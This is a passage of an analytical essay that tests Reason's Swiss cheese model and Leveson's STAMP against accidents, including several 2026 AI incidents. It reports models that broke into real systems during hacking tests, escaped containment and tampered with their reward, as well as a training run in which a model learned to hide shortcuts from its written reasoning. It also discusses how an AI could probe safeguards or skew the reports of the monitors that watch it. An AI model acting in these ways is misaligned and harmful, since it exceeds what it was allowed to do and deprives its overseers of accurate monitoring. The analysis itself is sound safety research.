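The damage is limited in some respects. METR saw the evidence and listed the important items it could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are, which is not the case with most latent conditions. Anthropic also left the unwelcome headline alone. It made no redactions to an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it could have vetoed the whole review. Nothing here suggests that it hid evidence to look safer.

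The redactions leave everyone dependent on a single assessor. If METR misread the data, or if its ties to the industry made it too lenient, other researchers could not find the error by checking its work. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR also published its review almost four months after the July models it concerned. At twice the old pace, models would advance as much in that time as they once did in about seven and a half months. By then a company may be using newer models to build the next ones.

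More people could check the evidence without the public or rivals seeing it. Transluce will take a step in this direction by giving its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though the committee is part of the organization under inspection. California lets developers redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. A public authority with a duty of confidentiality and the power to demand documents could go further and have a second team check METR's analysis. It could also ask Anthropic's staff how the August wording came about, an organizational question that METR's estimate of the speed-up does not cover.

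## Do recorded incidents show latent conditions at work?

An incident supports the latent-condition account if someone has documented an earlier decision by designers, managers or regulators, which safeguards it weakened, and how. A failed safeguard is not enough by itself. An attacker may have found a flaw that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, in which case there may be no organizational cause. A later repair also proves little, since a sensible company may add a safeguard as a precaution. The source of the documentation matters too, because an investigator who can demand phone records will learn things that a company's own account may omit.

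### A death in Tempe

The Uber crash that Kroll and colleagues cite happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The case is valuable because an official body with access to the company's data worked out the causes and published them, although one death is not what writers on AI risk mean by a catastrophe, and a car is very different from a frontier model.

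The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never correctly predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds remained, and the design relied on the operator to take over. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

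The board's preliminary report found that the self-driving system was "operating normally", with no faults (quoted in Connecticut Public, 2018). According to the same article, the operator told investigators that she had not used either of her phones until after the crash. Her phone records later showed that she had. An inquiry that relied on voluntary statements could have wrongly accepted her account.

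### Four safeguards lost before the trip

The car, a Volvo, came with factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's engineers disabled both whenever their own system was driving. The NTSB found that disabling these features without fully replacing them removed a layer of redundancy. Uber's system could brake to avoid a crash, but it was designed not to use emergency braking when that could only make an unavoidable crash less severe. These decisions directly created holes in the defences that would have existed no matter how carefully the operator watched the road.

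Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars. The board accepted that a new tablet display had made monitoring the system simpler. But the remaining operator still had more to do than before, and she had no colleague beside her who might have seen the pedestrian or objected to her using the phone.

Oversight of the operators was also weak. Each car had a camera facing the driver's seat, so supervisors could have checked afterwards whether operators were watching the road, but they rarely did. The board found that removing the second operator had made this neglect more harmful. The second operator had in effect provided two safeguards, by watching the road and by checking on the first operator. A single staffing decision removed both, so anyone who counted them as independent would have overestimated the protection.

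The company also had no adequate process for judging how such changes would combine. The board reported that Uber lacked risk assessment mechanisms and staff with a background in safety management. It recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system with a safety policy, procedures for managing risks, and checks on whether those procedures worked. Without such a system, a company can approve each change separately without considering their combined effect. An engineer may agree to switch off the Volvo's automatic braking because he assumes that two people are watching the road, while a manager removes one of them because she assumes that the car will brake.

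The board called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that seldom needs help. If the effect is typical, the company could have expected it. The operator's inattention was an active failure, but her employer had given her a job that encourages inattention and then removed the person most likely to notice it. The Tempe case therefore includes both kinds of harm that Reason describes, provoked mistakes and lasting holes in a system's defenses.

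At least six safeguards could have protected the woman. Before the trip began, the company's decisions and habits had removed or badly weakened four of them: the driving system's emergency braking, the Volvo's own systems, a second operator, and supervisors who reviewed the video. The other two were the driving system's ability to recognize her and the operator. The car was on its second loop of the test route that evening, and had completed the first under the same arrangements without hurting anyone.

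### What the board said about culture

The board gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It then listed three contributing failures by the company: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little done about complacency. It called these "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The board thus treated culture as the common cause of failures in several layers, whereas the Swiss cheese figure of Hendrycks and colleagues shows it as one layer among the others.

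The evidence for the finding about culture is weaker than the evidence for the individual decisions. In its summary, the board describes the bad culture as "exhibited by" the lack of risk assessment, oversight and safety specialists. The culture is supposed to explain nearly the same failures, so the argument is partly circular. Evidence from another source, such as a staff survey or a record of objections that managers ignored, would show more clearly that attitudes caused the decisions. Someone who doubts the finding about culture can still accept that Uber removed the second operator and that this weakened two safeguards.

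The distinction affects the remedy. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and made the Volvo's safety systems available during tests. These changes restored layers of protection, but only the planned safety management system dealt with how the company would make its next decision about those layers.

There were also governance gaps outside the company. Arizona had no process for reviewing a company's safety arrangements before it tested automated cars on public roads, and still had none when the board reported in 2019. Federal safety self-assessments were voluntary. The board listed the state's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. An application process could have made Uber explain how it would deal with inattentive operators, though nobody can know whether the state's reviewers would have objected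 to its answer.

### A penalty in the wrong place

No recent incident at an AI developer has had a comparable public investigation. Most of what is known comes from the developers' own accounts, and Google's case is among the clearest. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other models can read it for signs of cheating or deception, so it serves as a layer of defence. It works only as long as the model writes down what it is actually doing.

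Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model learned not to mention some of its shortcuts. The number it mentioned fell by 61 per cent, while the share it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

The number of shortcuts in the written reasoning fell sharply, so a developer with only that reasoning to go on might have concluded that the penalty had worked. This makes the fault more dangerous than a broken alarm, because the safeguard's readings improved as it became less reliable. Google discovered the problem because it had another way of telling when the model took a shortcut.

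The case also fits awkwardly into Reason's two categories. Misconfiguring a training run looks like an active failure, a slip by someone working directly on the system. But active failures in Reason's account have brief effects, and this one changed the model's behavior for as long as anyone used that version. In AI development, an engineer's slip can become a latent condition within hours because training builds its effects into the model.

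Google drew a useful technical lesson from the episode, which is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Calling the event an accident leaves open who checks the settings of a training run, how much time they get, and whether anyone had recently cut that time, all of which an investigator looking for an upstream decision would also want to know.

### When the same accident happens twice

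Anthropic has made a similar error. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought (CoT) to the training signal in around 8 per cent of training episodes. This was at least the second independent incident of its kind at Anthropic. Redwood, an outside research organization, argues that the repetition shows Anthropic's processes were inadequate.

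Repeated slips are reasonable evidence of a latent condition. A single slip may be bad luck, but two separate slips with the same result suggest that nothing in the company reliably catches such slips. But outsiders who see only the results cannot tell which process was missing or who decided to do without it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, traced accidental training on the chain of thought to several misconfigurations. The company said that the search had exposed other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. It also reported that some of its reinforcement learning environments, the artificial tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards, had flaws that let a model earn the reward by cheating. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide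 on each one that the automated checks flagged, and flaws began to appear faster than the company could fix them.

This is the most specific organizational explanation in the developers' disclosures. Anthropic says it built new training tasks faster than it could check them, so the queue for human judgement grew too fast and the review layer suffered. It adds that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training longer. This may be an early form of the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA, or the reviewers may have been busy.

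Anthropic did act before the summer's incidents. In February it threw away three days of training after seeing signs of cheating, and in April it froze all changes to its environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems and reinstated these only once they were fixed. Both steps slowed the company while it was competing with others, which is some evidence that its managers did not always put speed first. But Anthropic does not explain who had set the earlier pace, or why its capacity for checking had not kept up.

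Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the summer's incidents, in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that were known to reward cheating. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, misbehaved less. The experiment shows that training concentrated on flawed tasks can produce such behaviour. It is weaker evidence about a normal training run, where such tasks are a minority, and Anthropic treats the connection to the real incidents as a hypothesis.

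### An open connection to the internet

Anthropic first described three of those incidents on 30 July. Each happened during a hacking test in which a model had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. The model's usual safeguards against hacking were off so that the testers could see what it could do. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but there was. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the tests.

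The open connection had gone unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth case from January, also in a test built by the same partner. The company's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed it. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The outside review thus helped expose the problem before the reviewers had read anything, because staff had to assemble the records for them.

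A misunderstanding between two organizations is a plausible latent condition, since each may assume that the other has closed the connection. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. During the spring it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by partners. The company now asks partners to verify that the test environment is isolated before each evaluation they run.

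It remains unclear who should have noticed. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks whether anyone collected network logs from the test environments and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". The office also repeats a question from 10 August that Anthropic's first reply had not addressed, about whether anyone at either company had seen unusual activity before 23 July. The answers would distinguish a technical mistake from a gap in responsibility.

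In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking test because this was its standard practice at the time. The model's safeguards against hacking were also off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. The institute has since changed its practice.

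The institute's case passes the test more clearly than Irregular's, even though nobody had made a configuration error in it. Testers had a defensible reason to turn off the safeguards, which hide what a model can do. Because internet access was also left on, little except the model's own restraint could keep it from affecting the public.

Upstream decisions only partly explain these incidents. Lu and Bengio (2026) note in *AI SAFETY* that in one of the tests run with Irregular, an older model continued after recognizing that its target was probably real, while a newer model in another test stopped. Both had the same open connection. The difference came from the models' training, which is why Anthropic regards the incidents as failures of alignment as well as of operations.

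### The police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less severe events. Claude worked around restrictions on websites, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and afterwards suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

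Fortune reported in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little of anyone's time. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable. The delay is more informative about the company's safeguards than the tip is, because a monitoring system that takes two months to notice a harmless message might take as long to notice a harmful one.

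In August, Anthropic had described a practice that might explain the delay, though it was not discussing this case. For most evaluations, it had run automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts, and only afterward. A decision to sample would be a good example of a latent condition, since it saves computing power every day and matters only when something happens in a transcript outside the sample. But no published evidence connects the sampling to the police tip. The delay could equally have come from a slow investigation or from lawyers deciding what to tell the police.

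### A warning in May and a pause in September

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models appears to involve a latent condition. It is hard to blame a manager for the software flaw that let the models escape from an isolated test environment, because nobody had known about it. But Lu and Bengio report that in late May an OpenAI team noticed some AI agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The team did not understand how significant this was, and the tests continued until security monitoring set off a wider investigation on 19 July.

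The company therefore had evidence of a hole for about seven weeks and did not act on it. People may have seen the behaviour and come to regard it as normal, or those who saw it may have lacked information that colleagues elsewhere had. To find out, an investigator would need to know whom the team told and whether anyone had time to follow up. Lu and Bengio classify the failure as inadequate monitoring. Their table of 2026 failures has categories for the model and the technical system around it, but none for staffing, deadlines or authority. They do call for better governance, mainly so that organizations can collect and share evidence about safety.

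In August, OpenAI slowed its work and announced tighter security for its research environments, giving the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons for the slowdown. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in mid-September the company disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Another research model then gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

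A second containment failure less than five weeks after the August announcement might mean that the company, like the executives in the "Weak Safety Culture" story, had fixed the specific flaw but not its cause. It might also mean that such models are very hard to contain, or that the improvements were not yet finished.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools, because isolation alone had not been enough. In October, METR had reported gaps in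 OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

Most of these changes add layers or close holes, and OpenAI presents them as defence in depth. One acts earlier, on the decision to continue training. During the September pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, the reverse of what happened before the Challenger launch. Its effect would depend on who reads the documents and whether they can refuse to let the run continue.

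### What companies leave out

Together, these disclosures show that one upstream fault can weaken a safeguard for a long time without anyone noticing. Google measured the effect. Anthropic's partner ran tests with an open connection in January or earlier, and Anthropic did not find out until July. These cases are a problem for sceptics who think investigators invent latent conditions in hindsight, because the weakness existed and could be measured before anyone had suffered serious harm.

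Developers rarely report why the organization let the fault happen. Some of the reasons may be innocent. A decision to hurry may leave no written record, whereas a misconfigured server leaves a log. Engineers usually write the technical analysis, and they may not know why a budget was small. Anthropic also withheld details about the affected websites at their owners' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in them. But a company also has an interest in describing a fault as a technical problem it has already solved, because that embarrasses fewer people than admitting that managers ignored a warning.

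The NTSB does not assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages from the accident. A developer that publishes an honest account of its own bad decisions has no such protection, so lawyers may advise even well-meaning managers to say less. Legal duties to report incidents can force a company to disclose an event without making it explain the decisions behind it.

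The disclosures are also a biased sample, because the companies chose what to look for and what to publish. They can report only what they detected, so failures are least likely to appear where monitoring is weakest. The published cases mostly did little damage, perhaps because serious harm is rare or because companies are more willing to discuss minor events. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and without that disclosure the four incidents might still be unknown. The absence of published incidents may therefore mean that a developer has excellent safeguards or that it has not searched.

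For the same reason, nobody should rank companies by the number of incidents they admit. Anthropic found its fourth case because it went back to look, and a less thorough company would have reported three. Nor can the sample show how often latent conditions cause incidents, or how many incidents have no organizational cause. Individual cases can still be informative, and they differ in how much of the test they meet:

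| Case | Documented upstream decision | Layer weakened | Evidence for the link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash in Tempe, 2018 | Switching off the Volvo's safety systems, removing the second operator, rarely checking on operators | Emergency braking, human monitoring, supervision | Official findings, based on company data | Passes |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 | Allowing internet access with the model's hacking safeguards off | Isolation of the test, safeguards against hacking | Nine of 43 runs affected real people or organizations | Passes |
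| Anthropic's training environments, spring 2026 | Building tasks faster than the company could vet them | Review of training tasks | The company's own account; the connection to later break-ins is a hypothesis | Passes for the review, open for the break-ins |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular, January to July 2026 | Reliance on a single layer; no named decision about who should check it | Isolation of the test | A misunderstanding left the connection open | Partly passes |
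| Google's misapplied penalty | None; Google called it an accident | Monitoring of the model's reasoning | Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent | Partly passes |
| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | None, though a team saw a warning in May and did not understand it | Isolation, monitoring | Tests continued for about seven weeks after the warning | Partly passes |
| False police tip from Claude Haiku 4.5 | None connected to the case | Detection of harmful actions | Only the two-month delay | Not shown |
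| OpenAI's loss of containment, September 2026 | None | Isolation | Only the repetition of an earlier kind of failure | Not shown |

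## Should AI risk analysis keep the Swiss cheese model at all?

An incident can fit Reason's terms even if his model is a poor tool for understanding it. Several safety scientists think the Swiss cheese model is too simple for modern systems and that their field should have replaced it years ago. A further argument against using it for AI is that a capable system might look for the holes in its own safeguards.

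### Dominoes and slices

Larouzee and Le Coze explain that the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel sorts accident models by how they connect causes. Simple linear models describe one event leading to the next. Complex linear models, which he says include Reason's Swiss cheese model, combine latent conditions with unsafe acts, but causation still runs in one direction. These models encourage people to strengthen defences. Systemic models describe causes and effects that act on each other. Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, adds that people who picture an organization as static and made of separate parts will check each part and neglect the whole.

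Nancy Leveson calls the Swiss cheese model's slices a new version of H. W. Heinrich's dominoes. Heinrich's book on industrial accidents, first published in 1931, described a row of five dominoes: a worker's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or mechanical hazard, an accident, and an injury. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) still groups the two models as chains of events.

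Hopkins answers that the two models use different ideas of cause. In a row of dominoes, pushing over the first is sufficient to bring down the last. In Reason's model, a barrier's failure is necessary for the accident but not sufficient, because the next barrier will normally stop the hazard. Hopkins adds that even Heinrich admitted his sequence often stopped partway, since a careless worker may never have an accident.

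This reply answers the comparison with dominoes, but the criticism that the model is linear is still partly right. Suppose an AI company's filter catches nearly every dangerous request. Managers see few incidents, conclude that testing before release matters less, and cut its budget, so more dangerous models end up behind the filter. The 2000 drawing cannot show how one safeguard's success weakens another, because its arrow passes through the slices only once.

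Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics attack only the 2000 drawing and ignore the earlier versions, one of which had arrows for feedback. They are right about the history, and their reply defends Reason well as a theorist. It is less helpful to people who use the model today, because the AI overviews that include a Swiss cheese diagram show the slices without the earlier planes or arrows.

They also suspect some critics of commercial motives, because consultants sell rival methods of analysis. But Reason and Wreathall ran a consulting company too, and the quality of a method doesn't depend on who profits from it.

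Other critics find the model too vague to use, since it gives no way to identify a slice or a hole in a real organization. Reason and two colleagues answered in 2006 that they had never meant it as a detailed method. Others have since built such methods on it, and *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) compares one of them with competing methods.

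### A comparison on one derailment

On 23 February 2007 a passenger train derailed at Grayrigg in Cumbria, north-west England, and one passenger died. The bars that held the movable rails of a set of points in position had failed one after another. Five days earlier a local track manager had volunteered to combine a routine inspection with his own, but had forgotten to check the points. Nobody at a review meeting noticed the omission, and the records wrongly showed a completed inspection. The underlying causes of these mistakes were limited staff, restricted track access, and a poor understanding of how to maintain such points at Network Rail, the company responsible for the track.

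Underwood and Waterson analysed the derailment with Leveson's method, a mapping method called AcciMap, and a version of Reason's model that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau uses. All three led them to look at the whole system, from the rails up to the regulator. Leveson's method showed more clearly who was supposed to control what, and which information was missing. For example, the signalling system could not detect the failing points. But its results filled several documents, whereas those from the Australian version fitted on a single diagram that was easier to explain.

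Underwood and Waterson conclude that Reason's model remains viable. Their comparison covers one accident and reflects the judgement of two researchers. They worked from the official report, so none of the methods could uncover a cause that the investigators had missed. In the Australian version of the model that they used, the upper two of the five levels are for organizational and systemic problems. The result therefore supports a version of the model that includes organizations, but provides little evidence about the simple image of slices with holes.

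### Does the model treat failure as random?

Kroll and colleagues claim in a parenthesis, without citing any of Reason's work, that the model assumes random failure. Testing this claim requires asking whether "random" refers to the errors people make, the origin of the holes, or the moment when the holes line up.

Reason did not think errors or lasting holes arose by chance. His 1990 definition of error excluded failures due to "some chance agency", and he traced the lasting holes to decisions.

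Reason was less clear about why the holes line up. In 2000 he wrote only that they do so "momentarily". His remark that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns comes earlier in that article, where he criticises the person approach. In 2006 he and his colleagues described an accident as an "unlikely and often unforeseeable conjunction" of factors. This wording suggests chance but doesn't establish it, because an event can be hard to foresee without being random, as when a budget cut that few people knew about has weakened two safeguards.

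The claim is therefore wrong about the errors and the holes, but Reason's wording gives it some support on how the holes line up. Kroll and his co-authors have a stronger objection, which is that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Leveson built her alternative largely around such cases.

### Controllers from the legislature to the machine

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the flow low. The reactor overheated and released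 its contents into the air.

A defender of Reason's model can call that instruction a latent condition, since designers created it and it went unnoticed until something triggered it. But inspecting each part separately would have revealed nothing broken, because the danger came from how the parts combined. The alarm sounded, the software did what its authors intended, and the relief valve opened.

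Leveson therefore treats safety as a property of a whole system. A valve can be reliable by itself, but its safety depends on the plant around it. In her theory, STAMP, safety depends on constraints, such as a rule that the reactor must never hold active catalyst without enough cooling. A controller is any person, organization or device that enforces a constraint. Controllers form a hierarchy in which a legislature constrains regulators, regulators constrain companies, managers constrain their staff, and the staff or a computer constrains the machine.

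Orders pass down this hierarchy as laws, policies and work plans, and information passes back up as logs, incident reports and reviews. An accident happens when some level fails to impose a constraint or does not learn in time that the level below has broken one.

These controls tend to weaken under pressure to save money. Before the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut the workforce. Leveson argues that these decisions together, rather than any one of them, made the plant so dangerous that almost any slip could cause a disaster. She thinks that if workers had avoided the error that set off the leak, another error would have set it off. A similar leak the year before had much milder results.

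A Swiss cheese diagram could show refrigeration, maintenance and staffing as three slices, with cost cutting as the common cause of their holes. Reason's theory of latent conditions covers this well, and Hopkins considers Leveson's approach "very similar to Reason's". Bhopal is a difficult case for anyone who accepts a latent condition only if an investigator can name the decision behind it, because each cut might look harmless by itself. The investigator should then accept a dated series of decisions, provided that the records show what each one did to a safeguard.

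Leveson also warns that an extra safeguard can cause problems. NASA tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, so that one could cover for errors in the other. Every software problem found in the flight tests came from the part that managed the two versions, not from the simpler control software. A developer who adds a second AI monitor will need something to decide between the two monitors when they disagree, and that part can fail too.

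### A warning at OpenAI, run through the loop

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's theory to AI. In that theory, a controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to observe the system, a model of how the system behaves, and the power to change what the system does.

Dobbe's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of automated risk scores. Some families lost their homes. The scoring used inputs it should not have used, did not account for the harm a false accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguard against false accusations. More accurate scores would have led to fewer mistakes, but they would not have given a wrongly accused family a proper way to appeal.

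An analyst can ask the same questions about OpenAI's missed warning of May 2026, when a team saw AI agents reaching the internet without permission but testing continued for about seven weeks.

| Step | What the controller needs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A view of what the agents are doing | The team saw the behaviour |
| Understanding | A correct idea of what it means | The team did not realize how significant it was |
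| Deciding | A rule for behaviour that nobody can explain | It is unclear whether such a rule existed, or whom the team told |
| Acting | The authority and means to stop the tests | The tests went on until security monitoring led to a wider investigation on 19 July |

A list of layers would show that isolation and monitoring had failed, and would suggest a stronger test environment and a more sensitive monitor. Both may be worthwhile, but people at the company had already seen the behaviour in May, and a more sensitive monitor could have reported it again to people who still did not understand it. The table suggests easier fixes, such as a rule that any unexplained contact with the internet stops the test until a named person has investigated it.

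Timing is also easier to represent in a loop than in slices. Dobbe lists four kinds of control error: a wrong action, a missing action, an action at the wrong time, and one that continues too long or stops too soon. A slice either stops a hazard or lets it through, so a drawing of slices cannot show that a halt came seven weeks late.

An analyst can then repeat the questions one level up. OpenAI's managers control the testing team and depend on its reports to know what it has seen. A regulator, in turn, controls the company. If the law requires the company to report only serious incidents, the regulator cannot learn of a puzzling observation in May, even if it has the authority to act on one.

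The method is demanding to use. Underwood and Waterson needed more data for it than for the other methods, and Dobbe concedes that the flexibility of AI systems makes such models hard to build. The condition about understanding is especially hard to meet, because developers cannot yet reliably predict what their most capable models will do. Leveson's theory treats this lack of understanding as a gap in the control system but does not fill it. The theory also does not estimate the probability that several safeguards will fail together.

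For these reasons, a developer has little to gain from using only one of the models. The slices are useful as an inventory of safeguards. The developer could then use the loop model to ask, for each safeguard, what its operators can see, whether they understand it, and who has the authority to act. It would be a mistake to stop at the inventory, or to multiply its failure rates as if the layers were independent.

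### Catastrophe without a line of layers

Some accounts of AI catastrophe don't involve a single hazard getting past a row of safeguards. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, build up and interact. These harms gradually weaken political and economic institutions until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

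Adam Bales develops a related idea in *A Polycrisis Threat Model for AI*. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. An institution struggling with one crisis has less capacity to deal with the next, so AI could contribute to a catastrophe even if none of the crises would have been catastrophic alone.

In a Swiss cheese diagram, courts, regulators and the press would be slices that a hazard has to get through. In these two accounts, harm also weakens those institutions, which leads to more harm. Suppose forged videos make people distrust the news. Fewer people then believe a regulator's warning that an AI model is dangerous, and the resulting harm damages trust further.

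The term "latent condition" suits these accounts better than the image of slices, because lost trust can go unnoticed until a shock reveals it. But Reason traced latent conditions to decisions by people in charge, and a slow loss of trust may come from millions of small choices by companies and users. An investigator could not hold a claim about such a loss to the same standard of evidence as a claim about Uber's removal of a second operator.

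Accumulation is also hard to confirm while it is happening. Institutions recover and adapt as well as decline, so a list of recent harms does not show that society is approaching a threshold. Better evidence would be that similar shocks had become harder to recover from, for instance that power companies took longer than before to restore service after attacks of about the same size. Even then, AI might be only one of several causes of the slower recovery.

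### When the hazard looks for holes

An AI system trying to escape its restrictions could test one safeguard after another and remember what worked, and so could a person using AI to plan an attack. The hazards in Reason's examples, such as sea water entering a ferry through an open door, have no aims and do not search for gaps.

Suppose three independent layers each let through one attempt in ten. A hazard that strikes at random gets past all three about once in 1,000 attempts. But suppose an attacker can tell which layer stopped each attempt and can reuse whatever got past the earlier layers. The attacker then needs about ten attempts per layer, or roughly 30 in total, so the layers give far less protection even though they are as independent as before.

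Independent layers aren't enough against an attacker who learns from failed attempts. Limiting the number of attempts helps, as does hiding which safeguard blocked a request. Hopkins reasons that an accident would not have happened if any one of its barriers had worked. This is true of a particular accident, but a persistent attacker whose first route is blocked will try another.

Layers can still give the developer time to respond to an attack. If each failed attempt has a 5 per cent chance of alerting somebody, the developer has about three chances in four of receiving an alert before the attacker succeeds. The alert is useful only if someone reads it, understands it and can stop the system. The condition of the organization therefore matters more when an attacker is looking for holes, because an overworked team allows the attacker more attempts.

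Training can produce behaviour that gets past a weak check without the model or anyone else intending it, because training tries out many variations of behaviour and strengthens those that score well. In the Google training run with the misapplied penalty, the model learned to leave some shortcuts out of its written reasoning. The scoring favoured the omission, so the explanation does not require that the model wanted to deceive its developers.

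A more capable system might also change the organization that guards it. Developers may ask a model to write monitoring code, summarize test results for managers or carry out safety research. A model with aims of its own could use this work to leave a weakness in the code or make a bad result look better. Even a harmless model, if it does the work of a large team, leaves fewer employees who might notice a problem, object to a release or speak to a regulator.

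Reason traced latent conditions only to people, but in AI risk the hazard is an AI model that could create some of them itself. This would undermine his advice to "drain the swamp" of latent conditions, because the managers responsible for removing them might be relying on the AI model to find them.

Leveson's theory has the same problem. She assumes that control passes down a hierarchy and information comes back up, but a system that writes the reports its controllers read can influence their decisions. An analyst can at least add this influence to her diagram as another arrow and ask how to limit it. One way is to keep part of the control loop outside the system's influence, for example by using logs it cannot edit and having people read the original records as well as its summaries.

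The break-ins and escapes of 2026 were mainly failures to contain models and to notice what they did. The idea that a model might deliberately weaken its developer's organization is based more on reasoning about future systems than on recorded cases. But attackers and training both tend to find holes, and this weaker claim is enough to rule out treating the holes as accidents unrelated to the hazard.

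### Can latent conditions explain too much?

An analyst could drop the slices and keep the theory of latent conditions, but the theory has critics too. Reason was among the first, remarking in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards remote causes. Larouzee and Le Coze also quote a 2004 article's warning that investigations can become a "desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders", even when ordinary human error was the main cause. If an engineer at an AI company mistypes a setting, an automatic check on that setting may be a better response than a long inquiry into the board.

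Investigators have a lot of freedom in choosing what to call the cause. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot entered "R" into the flight computer instead of "ROZO" and the plane turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the entry, including haste in the cockpit, poor training by the airline, charts that did not match the computer, and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. She concludes that an analysis should include all seven.

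Hopkins accepts that any accident has countless necessary causes. For example, an injured worker would have been unharmed if he had stayed at home that day. He recommends concentrating on the causes that somebody can control, which removes the useless ones but still leaves a long list. The chief executive of an AI company controls the budget, the schedule and the hiring, and almost any failure will be connected to these in some way.

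The choice is harder because Dekker and Hopkins disagree about hindsight. Dekker objects that investigators who know the outcome will judge earlier decisions unfairly. Hopkins replies that this matters when the aim is to assign blame, but that hindsight is an advantage when the aim is to prevent the next accident, because it reveals what the people involved could not see.

His distinction is useful but does not remove the problem. Suppose a company made ten changes to its safety work in a year, including a cut to the security budget and a switch to new test software, and a model then escaped from a test. An investigator who knows about the escape will pay most attention to the budget cut, even if the new software mattered more. The investigator has blamed nobody, but the company may still spend its money on the wrong repair.

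A latent condition found in most accidents is also a poor predictor of them if it is nearly as common where no accident occurs. In a hypothetical industry, one developer in ten has a serious accident. Safety teams were understaffed at 90 per cent of those developers and at 80 per cent of the rest. Learning that a company's safety team is understaffed would then raise the estimate of its risk only from 10 to about 11 per cent. An investigator who studied only the accidents would find understaffing in nearly all of them and might conclude that it was a powerful cause.

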